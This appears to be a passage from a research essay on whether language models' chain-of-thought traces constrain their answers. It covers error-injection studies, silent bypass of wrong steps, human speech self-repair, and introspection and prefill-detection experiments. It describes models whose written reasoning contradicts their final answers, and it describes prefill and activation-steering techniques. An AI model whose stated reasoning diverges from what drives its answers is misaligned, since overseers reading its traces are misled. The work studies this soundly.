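Both kinds of error propagated more on the harder task, and for wrong numbers the rate was about 16 times as high as on the easier one. Jia and Mu then fitted a statistical model to all 28,584 continuations from the original and added experiments. Task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for 0.8%.

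That figure makes the type of error look less important than it is, because it is a share of what the statistical model explained, not of all the differences between continuations. In the multistep arithmetic task, replacing a false statement with a wrong number raised propagation by 46 percentage points, a larger effect than difficulty had on false statements. Jia and Mu say this is because a wrong number does damage only when the task itself is arithmetic. On two other BBH tasks, counting objects and evaluating logical expressions, wrong numbers propagated slightly less than false statements. An auditor should therefore inject errors into the steps that the answer depends on, because a low propagation rate may only mean that the error was irrelevant to the task.

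The evidence that difficulty matters is stronger within MMLU, where the format and the types of error stay the same. Propagation ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on questions about global facts. The size of a wrong number made little difference. In the multistep arithmetic task, adding 1 to a number led to propagation in 68.1% of cases, and more than doubling it led to propagation in 64.5%. Yee and colleagues had found that size mattered, but they compared more extreme cases and used stronger models.

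Difficulty here is relative to the model. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed the injected errors more often, in 12.4% of cases on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. A small reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, was also less accurate than Gemma on every set, but it followed the errors in only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases. Jia and Mu attribute this to its training, which encourages a model to check its work. But they injected the errors into the worked solution that this model writes after its reasoning trace. If the trace was still in the context window, the model could have read the right result there.

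### What counts as a correction

It is usually easy to tell whether an answer is wrong, but much harder to tell whether a model that got the right answer corrected an error or bypassed it. In one trace, Jia and Mu inserted the false claim that "not(True)" evaluates to True. The model then evaluated the whole expression using the correct value, False, without mentioning the claim. It may have rejected the claim or never used it, and the text would look the same in either case.

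Jia and Mu first sorted such cases by looking for words like "wait" and "actually". This failed partly because some injected errors contained those words. They then had another language model, Claude Haiku, read and label each continuation. They instructed it to count a continuation as a correction if it used the right value in the calculation, even if it didn't mention the error.

To test the effect of the judge's instructions, Jia and Mu had the 15,336 continuations without error propagation judged again under four versions of them. The share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0%, when the instructions defined bypass strictly, to 89.2%, when they defined correction strictly. The rate of error propagation could not change, because the judge saw only continuations that Jia and Mu had already classed as not propagating the error. The test therefore shows that this rate doesn't depend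 on where the judge draws the line between correction and silent bypass, but not that the rate is accurate.

They also asked two people to label 500 continuations independently. The two agreed on 97.4% of them and always agreed on whether an error had propagated. But their labels matched the published three-way labels in only 76.0% of cases. In most of the mismatches, the judge had called the continuation a correction and both people had called it a bypass. The version of the instructions that defined correction strictly came closest to the human labels, at 84% agreement.

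The choice of instructions changes how often the model appears to correct errors openly. Under the original instructions, Gemma's continuations across all three sets were 45.3% silent bypass, 26.9% open correction and 27.8% error propagation. Under the strict definition of correction, silent bypass rises to about 64% and open correction falls to about 8%. The share of errors that the model openly corrects, among those it doesn't follow, therefore drops from more than a third to about one in nine.

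The human readers also checked 35 BBH continuations that the software had marked as propagating the error, and found that 14 contained the right answer. In most of those 14, the program that extracted the answers had picked up a stray letter "A" from the text. In a small random sample, the readers found propagation in 6 of 25 BBH cases, while the published labels had 11. The readers' rate for BBH was still higher than for MMLU (4 of 27) and GSM8K (0 of 8), so the order of the three sets is unchanged, but the 40.9% for BBH is probably too high.

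Some continuations would be hard to classify under any instructions. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes a response in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash called an injected arithmetic error a typo and recalculated the value. Another continuation began with a promise to review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, but never identified the mistake. An auditor could separately record whether the text identifies the wrong step and whether later steps use the right value. The "not(True)" case would then be recorded as "not identified, right value used", and the auditor wouldn't have to guess what the model had done internally.

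### Predicting the outcome and changing it

The model's activations around the injected error partly predict the outcome. Jia and Mu trained probes that assigned Gemma's continuations to the three categories with 75.3% accuracy, about 8 percentage points better than always guessing the most common category. The same kind of probe had reached 99.9% with labels from the original keyword search. It had apparently learned to recognise the types of injected error that the keyword rule treated differently, which made its near-perfect score an artefact of the labels.

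They then tried to change the outcome by steering the model along the direction that a probe used to recognise error propagation. In 11,556 steered continuations, this had no more effect than steering in a random direction. Combining eight directions worked a little better. At the strongest setting, 14 of 57 continuations that had followed the error changed to another outcome, but those that had bypassed it hardly ever changed.

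### Wrong traces with right answers

Larger and newer reasoning models usually recover from injected errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the traces of nine open models in seven ways, including adding a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters or unrelated text, and harmlessly paraphrasing the trace. They used only problems that all the models could solve, and ran each altered trace eight times. In most settings, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of the eight runs. Larger models recovered more often, and changes near the start of a trace did more harm than later ones.

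A correct final answer doesn't mean that the model repaired its trace. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, checked the trace's conclusion and the final answer separately. In one of their problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. The experimenters started the model's trace with a calculation in which 3 + 4 = 6. The model continued to 10 eggs and $20. Then it closed the trace and, in its answer to the user, wrote that 3 + 4 = 7 and that Janet earns $18.

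On GSM8K problems with an error injected into the trace, three models based on DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer without correcting the trace in between 55% and 78% of responses. They corrected the trace in fewer than 6%. A small Qwen3 model corrected the trace in 42.7% of cases and reached the right answer without correcting it in another 20.1%. An auditor who read only the DeepSeek traces would usually have predicted the final answer incorrectly.

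Phan and colleagues believe that the models detect the error internally and correct it without saying so. They averaged the models' activations during the final answer in responses where the model had recovered silently, subtracted the average for ordinary responses, and used the difference to steer the models. Adding it raised Qwen3's accuracy on the altered GSM8K problems from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also made the models somewhat better at finding errors in other people's solutions.

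So steering can affect how a model recovers, despite Jia and Mu's mostly negative result. The two teams used different models and obtained their directions differently, and Jia and Mu's result applies only to the directions and layers they tried. What Phan and colleagues' direction represents is less clear. The final answer contradicts the trace in a silent recovery but agrees with it in an ordinary response, so the direction may partly encode this disagreement rather than an earlier detection of the error.

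### Injected errors and a model's own errors

Silent recovery was much rarer when the models made the mistakes themselves. Without injected errors, at most 1.9% of GSM8K responses had a wrong trace and a right answer. But most traces in this condition were correct, so a fairer measure is the share of wrong traces that still came with a right answer. Calculated from Phan and colleagues' figures, that share was about 5% to 11%, depending on the model.

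Injected errors usually go into problems that the model can solve, whereas a model's own errors tend to occur in problems that it can't. In the earlier example of "7 × 8 = 54", the wrong number could be an unlucky draw or the output that the network rated most likely. An injected error resembles the unlucky draw, because the model would probably have computed the right value itself and will probably do so if it recalculates. If the network rated 54 most likely, recalculating will probably give 54 again.

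Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) had a similar difficulty when they tried to teach models to correct themselves. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, they trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and simple Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training examples contained artificial errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to flag and correct artificial errors, but their accuracy at multiplication rose by less than 5 percentage points. At Sudoku, two of them gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing.

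The researchers then tested the models on real errors made by versions of the same models trained only on correct examples. The Qwen model recognised 94% of artificial Sudoku errors but only 8% of real ones. In multiplication, Google's Gemma recognised 83% of artificial errors but only 20% of real ones. More than 95% of a sample of real multiplication errors also appeared among 10,000 artificial ones, so the artificial errors were not obviously unrealistic. The real errors differed in context, because they occurred at the points where the models were prone to make them.

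Qwen flagged 78% of real multiplication errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it wrote the same wrong step again. An auditor therefore shouldn't count "I made a mistake" as an open correction without checking the step that follows.

The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on two narrow tasks, so we can infer little about today's leading systems from the exact rates. But the experiment shows that a model can handle injected errors almost perfectly and still miss most of its own, so a high recovery rate in the injection test is not evidence that a model will catch the errors it tends to make.

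### Stored result or fresh calculation

When Gemma continues with "So she has 8 apples total" after a step that gives 12, it may have stored the 8 while reading the question. Or it may have recalculated it when needed, as in the triangle problem. Jia and Mu tried to make recalculation less likely by having the model continue its own trace, since asking for the answer in a new turn would encourage it to solve the problem again. But the model can still read the 5 and the 3 in the question either way.

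Other experiments show that a stored answer is at least possible. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five models yes-or-no questions and used probes to predict the final answer just before the trace began. A probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. For the same version of Gemma that Jia and Mu used, the scores were above 0.95 on three tasks and 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the steps improved accuracy most. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), the answer "Canberra" was readable in a smaller Gemma model at the question mark, before the model had written "Australia" in its reasoning.

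Cox and colleagues also steered models along the directions their probes had found. This changed answers more often than steering in random directions did, and the trace sometimes changed to match. In one case, a model justified its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, they steered the model at every token it wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that an unsteered model relies on an answer stored before the trace.

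A model that has an answer available before it writes a trace may still follow the trace. One task was to spot anachronisms in statements about historical events. The answer could be predicted almost perfectly before the trace, and writing a trace made little difference to most models' accuracy. But when Cox and colleagues supplied a trace that argued for the wrong answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Error propagation therefore shows that a wrong trace can override whatever the model had available, but not that the model needed its original trace.

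Phan and colleagues hid the question so that the model could see only the faulty trace. Their largest model still recovered silently in 66.8% of cases, compared with 74.0% when the question was visible. They concluded that the models were not simply ignoring the trace and solving the problem again.

Hiding the question doesn't settle this, because the trace itself said that Janet eats 3 eggs and bakes with 4, that there are 16 eggs and that each sells for $2. The model could add 3 and 4 again without the question, and it wrote out that sum in its final answer. In another version, the experimenters closed the trace immediately after the wrong sum. The largest model then recovered in 80.1% of cases, and Qwen3's rate of silent recovery rose from 20.1% to 80.5%. We would expect this if the models were recalculating, since there was less faulty reasoning to mislead them.

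The researchers also tested whether the models had memorised the answers to a well-known set of problems. When they rewrote the problems with new numbers and settings, the rates of silent recovery remained high, between 49% and 72%. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out fresh calculation, which a model can do as well on a new problem as on an old one.

Hiding only part of the question may be more useful than hiding all of it. *CASE* (2026) hid varying proportions of the question from Llama 3.1, and the answers depended more on the written trace as more of the question was hidden. Hiding the whole question reduced accuracy, partly because the model could no longer tell which statement to judge. In the apple problem, an experimenter could hide just the two numbers, but they would also have to be missing from the unaltered part of the trace.

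If the model then stopped writing 8, that would fit either a fresh calculation or a stored result, because a model that never saw the 3 could not have worked out the total while reading the question. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to change the stored result but leave the numbers readable. The activation patching used in the rhyme experiments might do this. The experimenter would replace the activations at the end of the question with those from a version in which the girl buys 2 apples, leaving the text and the activations for the numbers unchanged. If the model then bypassed the injected error by writing "So she has 7 apples total", it must have used a result stored at the end of the question. If it still wrote 8, it either calculated the total again or had stored it somewhere else.

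Until someone does an experiment like this, a silent bypass shows only that the altered step did not determine the answer. Jia and Mu say that they measure how far the trace constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation that produced the answer, and that a model with a high rate of silent bypass could still be writing faithful traces. In the apple problem, the original step, "5 + 3 = 8", could accurately describe a sum that the model did internally.

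## How people catch and correct their own slips

A language model that writes "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7" sounds like a speaker who has just noticed a slip. Speakers revise about one utterance in ten, according to Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020) in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*. Psycholinguists still disagree about how speakers notice their errors. Speakers may have only limited access to their own planning, so such access may not be what distinguishes their corrections from a model's.

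### What speakers repair

Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed 959 repairs by 53 Dutch speakers, who each described 53 patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. They made about one repair for every three descriptions. One speaker said, "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue". The speaker continued for three syllables after the wrong word, "left", then stopped, said "uh", went back to "from" and replaced "left" with "pink".

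| Type of repair | Number | Example, translated from Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | 399 (42%) | "Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black" |
| Finding a more suitable wording | 290 (30%) | "with a blue spot, a blue disc at the upper end" |
| Covert repair: a hesitation or repetition that changes nothing | 236 (25%) | "Then right, uh, grey" |
| Saying something else first | 10 (1%) | "We go straight on, or... We come in via red" |
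| Too confused to classify | 24 (2.5%) | |

Fewer than half of the repairs corrected an error. Only 8 corrected a wrong sound, the kind of slip that makes up most of Fromkin's collection. In a covert repair, nobody can tell what the speaker noticed or whether it was a false alarm. Even with recordings, two trained judges who classified the same 514 repairs initially agreed on only 73% of them.

Levelt knew the colour of every dot, so he could also count the errors that speakers didn't correct. They corrected 218 wrong colour names and left 254 uncorrected, a correction rate of 46%. Some of the uncorrected errors may not have been slips, because a speaker who mistook an orange dot for a pink one would have had no reason to correct "pink". Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite higher rates from Meringer's old collections, 50–63% for word errors and 70–80% for sound errors. But a correction makes a slip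 easier for a collector to notice, which may have raised those figures.

### Stopping and starting again

Levelt proposed that speakers stop as soon as they detect trouble, even in the middle of a word, as one speaker did in "to the ye..., to the orange node". But speakers tend to finish words that are not themselves wrong. They broke off inside the troublesome word in 23% of error repairs, but in only 7% of repairs that improved the wording. Levelt suggests that cutting a word short signals to the listener that the word is wrong.

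In about a quarter of all repairs, the speaker went on for at least one syllable after the trouble spot. These delayed stops fell at the end of a phrase less often than immediate ones did (66% versus 74%), which is evidence against the idea that the speakers had noticed the error at once and were finishing the phrase before they stopped. Levelt concluded that speakers are better at noticing errors near the end of a phrase. The errors in colour names support this, because speakers corrected about 15% of those that came well before the end of a phrase and 57% of those in the last word.

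After stopping, speakers often use an editing term such as "uh", "no" or "sorry". "Uh" is mostly a sign that the trouble has only just occurred. When speakers corrected a wrong word, they said "uh" in 33% of cases if they had stopped inside the word, 24% if they had stopped just after it and 15% if they had stopped later. The choice of other terms depends on the kind of trouble. Levelt's speakers often used *dus* ("thus") when they made their wording more precise, but never to correct an error. Levelt also cites a study of English in which "I mean" introduces the correction of a mistake and "or rather" introduces more precise wording, as in "lease, or rather, sublease my apartment".

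Speakers used no editing term in 38% of error repairs, so Jia and Mu's search for words like "wait" and "actually" would have missed some corrections by people too.

The repair itself usually keeps close to the interrupted phrase. In 92% of error repairs, speakers replaced the wrong element and left the rest of their wording alone. Levelt also found that a good repair follows nearly the same rule as two phrases joined by "and". If α is what the speaker said before stopping and γ is the repair, then

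"α, γ" is well formed if and only if some β makes "α β and γ" well formed

where β finishes the phrase that the speaker broke off. For example, "to the right is a green, a blue node" is an acceptable repair because "to the right is a green node and a blue node" is an acceptable sentence. "Did you go right, you go left?" sounds wrong, and so does "Did you go right and you go left?" Levelt checked 913 repairs against the rule and found 17 problematic cases. In 8 of these, the repair and the matching "and" sentence were equally bad or doubtful, as the rule predicts, so only 9 count against it.

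To make such repairs, speakers must still have the structure of the interrupted phrase available. This resembles Garrett's evidence from stranded endings, where the sentence's frame stays intact even though the speaker gets the words wrong.

### Listening to one's own speech

A speaker could get that structure directly from the planning process or by listening to the result. Levelt preferred the second explanation. In his account, a speaker forms a message, turns it into inner speech and then says it aloud. The speaker has access to the message and the inner speech, but little or none to the steps between them, such as choosing words and building the sentence. Speakers check for errors with the same system they use to understand other people. They work out what their inner or spoken words mean and compare that with what they wanted to say.

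Levelt first argued that people don't need a second system to detect their own speech errors, because they can already detect errors in other people's speech. He also argued that if speakers could watch themselves choose words, they should notice a wrong one immediately, but they often notice it several words later. He acknowledged that none of his findings came close to settling the matter.

If Levelt is right, a person who says "red" for "black" notices only that the word doesn't match the intended message, and doesn't see how the wrong word was selected. So an accurate correction is not evidence that the speaker knows what caused the error. Speakers do have the advantage of knowing what they meant to say, and it is unclear what would play that role when a language model checks its text.

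### Conflict between words

In 2011, Nazbanou Nozari, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz proposed a rival account, in which the production system can detect errors without any listening. While a speaker chooses a word, several candidates are active. If "cat" has an activation of 0.9 and "dog" has 0.1 (invented figures), there is little conflict between them. If the activations are 0.50 and 0.45, the conflict is high and an error is more likely. A general control system in the brain could respond to the conflict without any information about which word was right.

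In their simulations, a single threshold for conflict caught about half of the errors and gave false alarms on fewer than 1% of correct words. Slips are so rare that even this rate might produce too many false alarms. Suppose someone slips once in 1,000 words and the false-alarm rate is 0.5%. In 2,000 words, the threshold would catch one of the two slips and raise about ten false alarms. Some of the covert repairs Levelt described might be responses to false alarms, although the theory doesn't specify what a speaker does after an alarm, which Gauvin and Hartsuiker consider its main gap.

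Conflict also doesn't reveal an error when the wrong word is much more active than the right one, for example when their activations are 0.9 and 0.05. A measure based on a language model's token probabilities would likewise miss a wrong answer to which the model assigned a very high probability.

### Evidence from timing and aphasia

Speakers sometimes stop too quickly to have heard their own error. Hearing a word, recognising it and stopping takes an estimated 350 to 400 milliseconds. In one experiment that Gauvin and Hartsuiker review, the times from the start of an error to the interruption formed two groups, one peaking at around 140 milliseconds and the other about 500 milliseconds later. In an extreme example from Levelt's later work, "v- horizontal", the speaker had barely begun "vertical" before stopping.

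These early stops are evidence that people detect some errors internally, but both accounts allow for that. In 2001, Robert Hartsuiker and Herman Kolk simulated Levelt's perceptual loop theory. The simulation matched people's stopping times when it could check inner speech, but stopped much too late without that ability.

The late group should then consist of errors that people heard themselves make. But when experimenters drowned out speakers' voices with noise, the speakers detected just as many errors late. In another experiment, noise reduced detection of voicing errors, such as "b" for "p", from 72% to 19%. Detection of errors in where the mouth forms the sound fell only from 92% to 84%, presumably because speakers can feel where their tongue and lips are. Timing therefore suggests that people have several sources of information, but it doesn't show how the internal check works.

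Aphasia provides a more direct test of whether people check their speech with their comprehension system. If they do, damage to comprehension should impair self-correction, and people with good comprehension should be able to correct themselves. One woman with aphasia could understand almost no speech, although her hearing was intact. She still corrected or tried to correct many of her sound errors, but ignored her errors of meaning. Other patients understood speech well but failed to notice their own errors, even though some of them could detect errors in other people's speech.

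Gauvin and Hartsuiker conclude that these cases clearly contradict the perceptual loop. Their conclusion is notable because Hartsuiker had helped build the simulation that supported the loop, though the two were also proposing a new conflict-based model of their own. The psycholinguist Ardi Roelofs defended the perceptual account in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (2020). He reanalysed data from 15 people with aphasia and found that their ability to produce speech sounds correlated with their ability to perceive them, although the original researchers had found no relationship between sound errors and comprehension.

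Nozari agreed in her reply, *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (2020), that such correlations are unreliable. For example, a patient who is more willing to risk false alarms will catch more errors, whatever the state of their speech production system. She argued that a positive correlation supports a theory, but the lack of one doesn't refute it. Roelofs answered in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking* (2020) that the perceptual account doesn't require conscious checking and remains viable.

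The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Nozari, Dell and Schwartz had accepted that people also monitor their spoken words by listening to them, so the dispute is mainly about errors that people catch before speaking. *Mind what you say* (2014) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people seemed to use comprehension to monitor their spoken words but not their inner speech, though the method may have been too insensitive to detect monitoring of inner speech. I think the patients who correct sounds they can't understand are hard to explain without some check inside speech production.

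The most recent review, *Monitoring, control and repair in word production* (2025), treats noticing a problem, adjusting to it and fixing the error as separate tasks. It explains them using research on movement and general cognition.

### Slips provoked in the laboratory

In 1975, Bernard Baars, Michael Motley and Donald MacKay introduced a way to provoke slips. People read pairs of words silently and say a pair aloud only when they get a signal. The early pairs set up an order of first sounds, as in "bean reed", and the pair they are signalled to say reverses it, as in "reef beech". Some people then say "beef reach".

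Such slips produce real words more often than nonwords. Oppenheim and Dell (2007), in *Inner speech slips exhibit lexical bias, but not the phonemic similarity effect*, used the procedure with matched pairs. In "reef beech", "reef" can become the word "beef", while in "wreath beech", "wreath" can only become the nonword "beeth". They counted 84 slips that made a word and 65 that didn't. Dell and Reich had found the same tendency in everyday slips.

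Baars and his colleagues proposed that slips tend to form real words because of editing, in which speakers check what they plan to say and stop most of the nonwords. The main evidence is that the tendency disappears when the surrounding items are also nonwords, as if speakers had stopped checking whether each item was a word. Dell instead proposed that the tendency comes from feedback. In his account, as a speaker prepares the sounds of "beef", activation spreads from those sounds to the stored word and back, which strengthens them. "Beeth" has no stored word to strengthen it, so speakers are less likely to produce it in the first place.

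Experiments with taboo words give the best evidence that some editing happens. People made fewer slips on pairs such as "tool kits", where swapping the first sounds would produce something obscene, than on neutral pairs such as "tool carts". Their skin also showed a stronger stress response on the risky pairs, even when they said the words correctly. They had probably come close to the obscene version internally and stopped it. This doesn't rule out feedback, and both editing and feedback could favour real words.

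The number of slips that people say aloud can't separate the two explanations. If g is the number of slips that arise internally and c is the share that the speaker catches in time, then

word slips heard / nonword slips heard = g_word (1 − c_word) / [g_nonword (1 − c_nonword)]

Suppose 100 word slips and 100 nonword slips arise, and the speaker catches 20% of the word slips and 60% of the nonword slips before saying them. A listener hears 80 word slips and 40 nonword slips. If feedback instead produces 100 word slips and only 50 nonword slips, and the speaker catches 20% of each, the listener hears the same numbers.

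Every collection of spoken slips contains only the errors that got past the speaker's own checks. For this reason, Garrett couldn't tell why his collection had no slips beginning with "sd" or "sg". Training may also filter a language model's errors, since it discourages some kinds more than others. If a kind of error never appears in a model's traces, that alone doesn't show that the underlying computation never goes wrong in that way.

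### Slips in inner speech

Researchers can study slips before the filter catches them by asking people to report the ones they make silently. Oppenheim and Dell had 48 people memorise four-word tongue twisters such as "lean reed reef leech". Each person then recited the words four times at two words per second, either aloud or in their head, and stopped to report any error, as in "Oops, I said leaf reach instead of reef leech". Of the 6,144 recitations, 1,217 contained an error.

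| | Aloud | Silently |
|---|---|---|
| Slips that made a word | 48 | 36 |
| Slips that made a nonword | 21 | 20 |
| Slips between similar sounds, such as "r" and "l" | 66 | 39 |
| Slips between less similar sounds, such as "r" and "b" | 36 | 52 |

Slips produced real words more often than nonwords, both in inner speech and when people spoke aloud. Similar sounds switched places more often than dissimilar ones only when people spoke aloud. Oppenheim and Dell suggest that inner speech contains words and whole sounds but lacks much of the finer detail, such as how the mouth forms each sound.

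However, nobody can record a silent slip, so the right-hand column depends entirely on what people noticed. "Leaf" for "reef" may be harder to notice in one's head than "beef" for "reef". Oppenheim and Dell accept that the missing detail could be lost either in producing inner speech or in perceiving it. They also warn that the inner speech people check just before talking may be more complete than the kind they use when reciting silently. Silent slips, too, are therefore a filtered record of planning, because speakers have to notice and report them.

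### Hearing a word one did not say

In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested how far people rely on hearing to know what they have said. They analysed data from 78 Swedish speakers who took a Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the letters in a colour word. If the word "green" appears in grey letters, for example, the right answer is "grey". The participants heard their own voices through headphones that blocked most outside sound.

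Four times in 250 trials, the researchers replaced what a participant heard. A person who said *grå* ("grey") heard a recording of their own voice saying *grön* ("green"), or the reverse. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

Once participants detected a swap, they knew what to listen for, so the researchers excluded their later trials, leaving 155 trials. When the recording began within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the spoken word, participants detected only 32% of the swaps, even counting vague suspicions they mentioned afterwards. Of the 91 swaps that went undetected at any timing, participants accepted the inserted word as their own in 77, or 85%. In 35 of those 77 cases they reported having said the inserted word, in 15 they corrected themselves with remarks like "I mean grey", and in 27 they gave the right answer but later explained that they had been correcting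 a mistake. After ordinary trials, they repeated what they had said 99.4% of the time.

Some of these people therefore corrected an error they had never made. Their corrections were sincere and sounded normal, but the speakers were responding to the recording.

Critics recalculated the detection rate as about 73% (207 of 284) by counting all 129 excluded trials and the 14 inconclusive ones as detections. In their reply, *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) pointed out that participants detected 38% of the swaps on their first manipulated trial, before any of them had been alerted. This is the fairer figure for people who don't expect a trick, and it means most of them missed the first swap.

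The critics also argued that the Stroop test is demanding, which leaves people less attention for monitoring their speech. Lind and colleagues replied that the test makes monitoring unusually easy, because each trial has one right answer and people have just seen it. Both claims could be true. The two words sound alike in Swedish, and each was a plausible mistake in the test, so people might reject a less plausible substitution. Lind and colleagues themselves expect that nobody who named a picture of a cat would believe they had said "mat".

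Lind and colleagues took their results as evidence that speakers often don't know in detail what they mean before they speak, and work it out partly by listening to themselves. The experiment supports the claim about listening better than the claim about what speakers know beforehand. The participants had chosen and said the right colour, so they had presumably intended the right word. They misreported it a moment later, when the sound of their own voice outweighed their memory of the colour and the feel of the word in their mouth. An experimenter can run a similar test on a language model by inserting words it didn't write into its turn.

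## Whether a model notices its own errors and text it did not write

Many of the Swedish speakers who heard a word they hadn't said accepted it as their own. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a comparable test on Anthropic's Claude models. The model read a sentence and was asked which word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its answer with a random word, such as "bread". Text that someone else puts in a model's turn is called a prefill. When Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say "bread", it usually said the word was an accident.

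### A disowned word

The model could have reached this verdict by rereading the sentence and inferring that it was unlikely to have answered "bread", or by using activations from before the answer, which include its prediction of the next word.

Lindsey changed the earlier activations to find out whether they mattered. To get a pattern that stood for "bread", Lindsey took the activations just before a reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. When Lindsey added this pattern while Claude Opus 4.1 read the sentence, the model often claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

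Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The model accepted the prefill less often when the added pattern was for an unrelated word than when it matched the prefilled word. Adding the matching pattern only after the prefilled word didn't have a similar effect, so whether the model accepted the word depended on its activations before the word appeared.

This does not show that the model used a stored intention. The pattern was added to the sentence itself, so a model that worked out its answer again, without using its earlier prediction, would process the sentence with "bread" mixed in, and "bread" would seem a natural answer. Lindsey accepts that there is a range of possibilities between working out the answer again and looking up a finished intention.

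### Detecting an injection without naming it

In another experiment, Lindsey told models in the prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this with two large open models and 821 concepts. At the most effective layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, again with no false alarms in control trials. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. About three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

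When the researchers stopped the injection just before Qwen began to reply, it detected injections almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without recognizing what it is. A model may name the concept correctly only because the injection makes it talk about that concept.

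Part of the detection rate may also come from a general tendency to answer yes. At one setting, 29% of Qwen's coherent responses included the claim that it felt as though it had hands. Reports of injections were more common than this claim at the same setting, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect.

An alarm that ignores content can't fully explain the "bread" experiment, where the matching word had a larger effect than an unrelated one. The two findings are compatible if a model can compare a stored pattern with a word in the text but can't easily name the pattern on its own. People, too, often recognise a name they couldn't recall. The two abilities also peaked at different layers in Opus 4.1, which suggests separate mechanisms. An auditor could therefore give some weight to a model's report that a step looks foreign, but much less to its explanation of why.

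### Greater certainty on its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition that don't require asking the model anything. They measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

which is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and grows as it becomes less sure. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the median was 0.02 on its own responses and 1.74 on ordinary web text. A value of 1.74 is equivalent to choosing among about six equally likely tokens.

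Web text differs from chat responses in many ways, so the researchers also had five chat models answer the same 20 questions and then read one another's answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The pretrained-only version of Llama showed almost no such effect. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

Part of the explanation appears to be an internal signal of surprise. A token to which the model gave probability p has a surprise of S = −ln p. G. and Lindsey appended tokens of varying likelihood to a text and compared the entropy before (H) and after (H′):

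(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here a is the model's sensitivity to surprise, and β is the change after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The sensitivity was similar in every setting, but β was strongly negative in the chat format, where the model tended to become more certain even after an unremarkable token. A pattern in the model's activations also tracked surprise. Steering the model towards higher surprise raised its entropy, and steering it towards lower surprise reduced it. The model also represented its own entropy, but changing that representation had almost no effect on its output.

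Suppose the same relation holds in the middle of a calculation, and take the two earlier versions of "7 × 8 = 54". In the unlucky draw, "56" had a probability of 95% and "54" had 2%. Treating the remaining 3% as a single token, H is about 0.23 and the surprise of "54" is 3.9. The surprise is far above H, so the model should become less certain. In the preferred error, "54" had 70% and "56" had 20%. H is then about 0.80 and the surprise only 0.36, so the model should become more certain. A signal like this could help a model catch an unlucky draw but not a preferred error.

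Low entropy does not require the model to represent who wrote the text, either. The model's own responses consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability, and a memorised passage also produces low entropy. G. and Lindsey themselves point to the text's likelihood under the model and its familiarity from training as causes.

### Swapping the stored question

The same paper tests whether a model settles on a topic before it starts to answer. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each of eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For every prompt, the chat version of Llama chose from a narrower range of topics than the pretrained version. This doesn't necessarily mean that the chat version chose its topic early, because it could favour the same food each time without selecting it until it writes the name.

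They then started the answer with "Haggis is". The chat model had higher entropy for the rest of its answer when these words followed the open prompt than when they followed a request to describe haggis, as we would expect if the prefill conflicted with a topic the model already favoured. (One sentence in the paper has the direction reversed, but the abstract, section heading, figure caption and discussion all match the result given here.) The pretrained model showed the opposite pattern.

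Next, G. and Lindsey told the chat model that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. Once it had finished the answer, they asked it whether researchers had done so. As a model reads, it stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, in a cache that later tokens use to retrieve information. After the model had written its answer, the researchers replaced the cache entries for the user's question with entries from another question and left the entries for the answer unchanged.

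| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers "Think of a food" freely; entries then come from "Describe haggis" | Correctly says "not prefilled" | Wrongly says "prefilled" |
| "Think of a food" with the prefill "Haggis is"; entries then come from "Describe haggis" | Correctly says "prefilled" | Wrongly says "not prefilled" |

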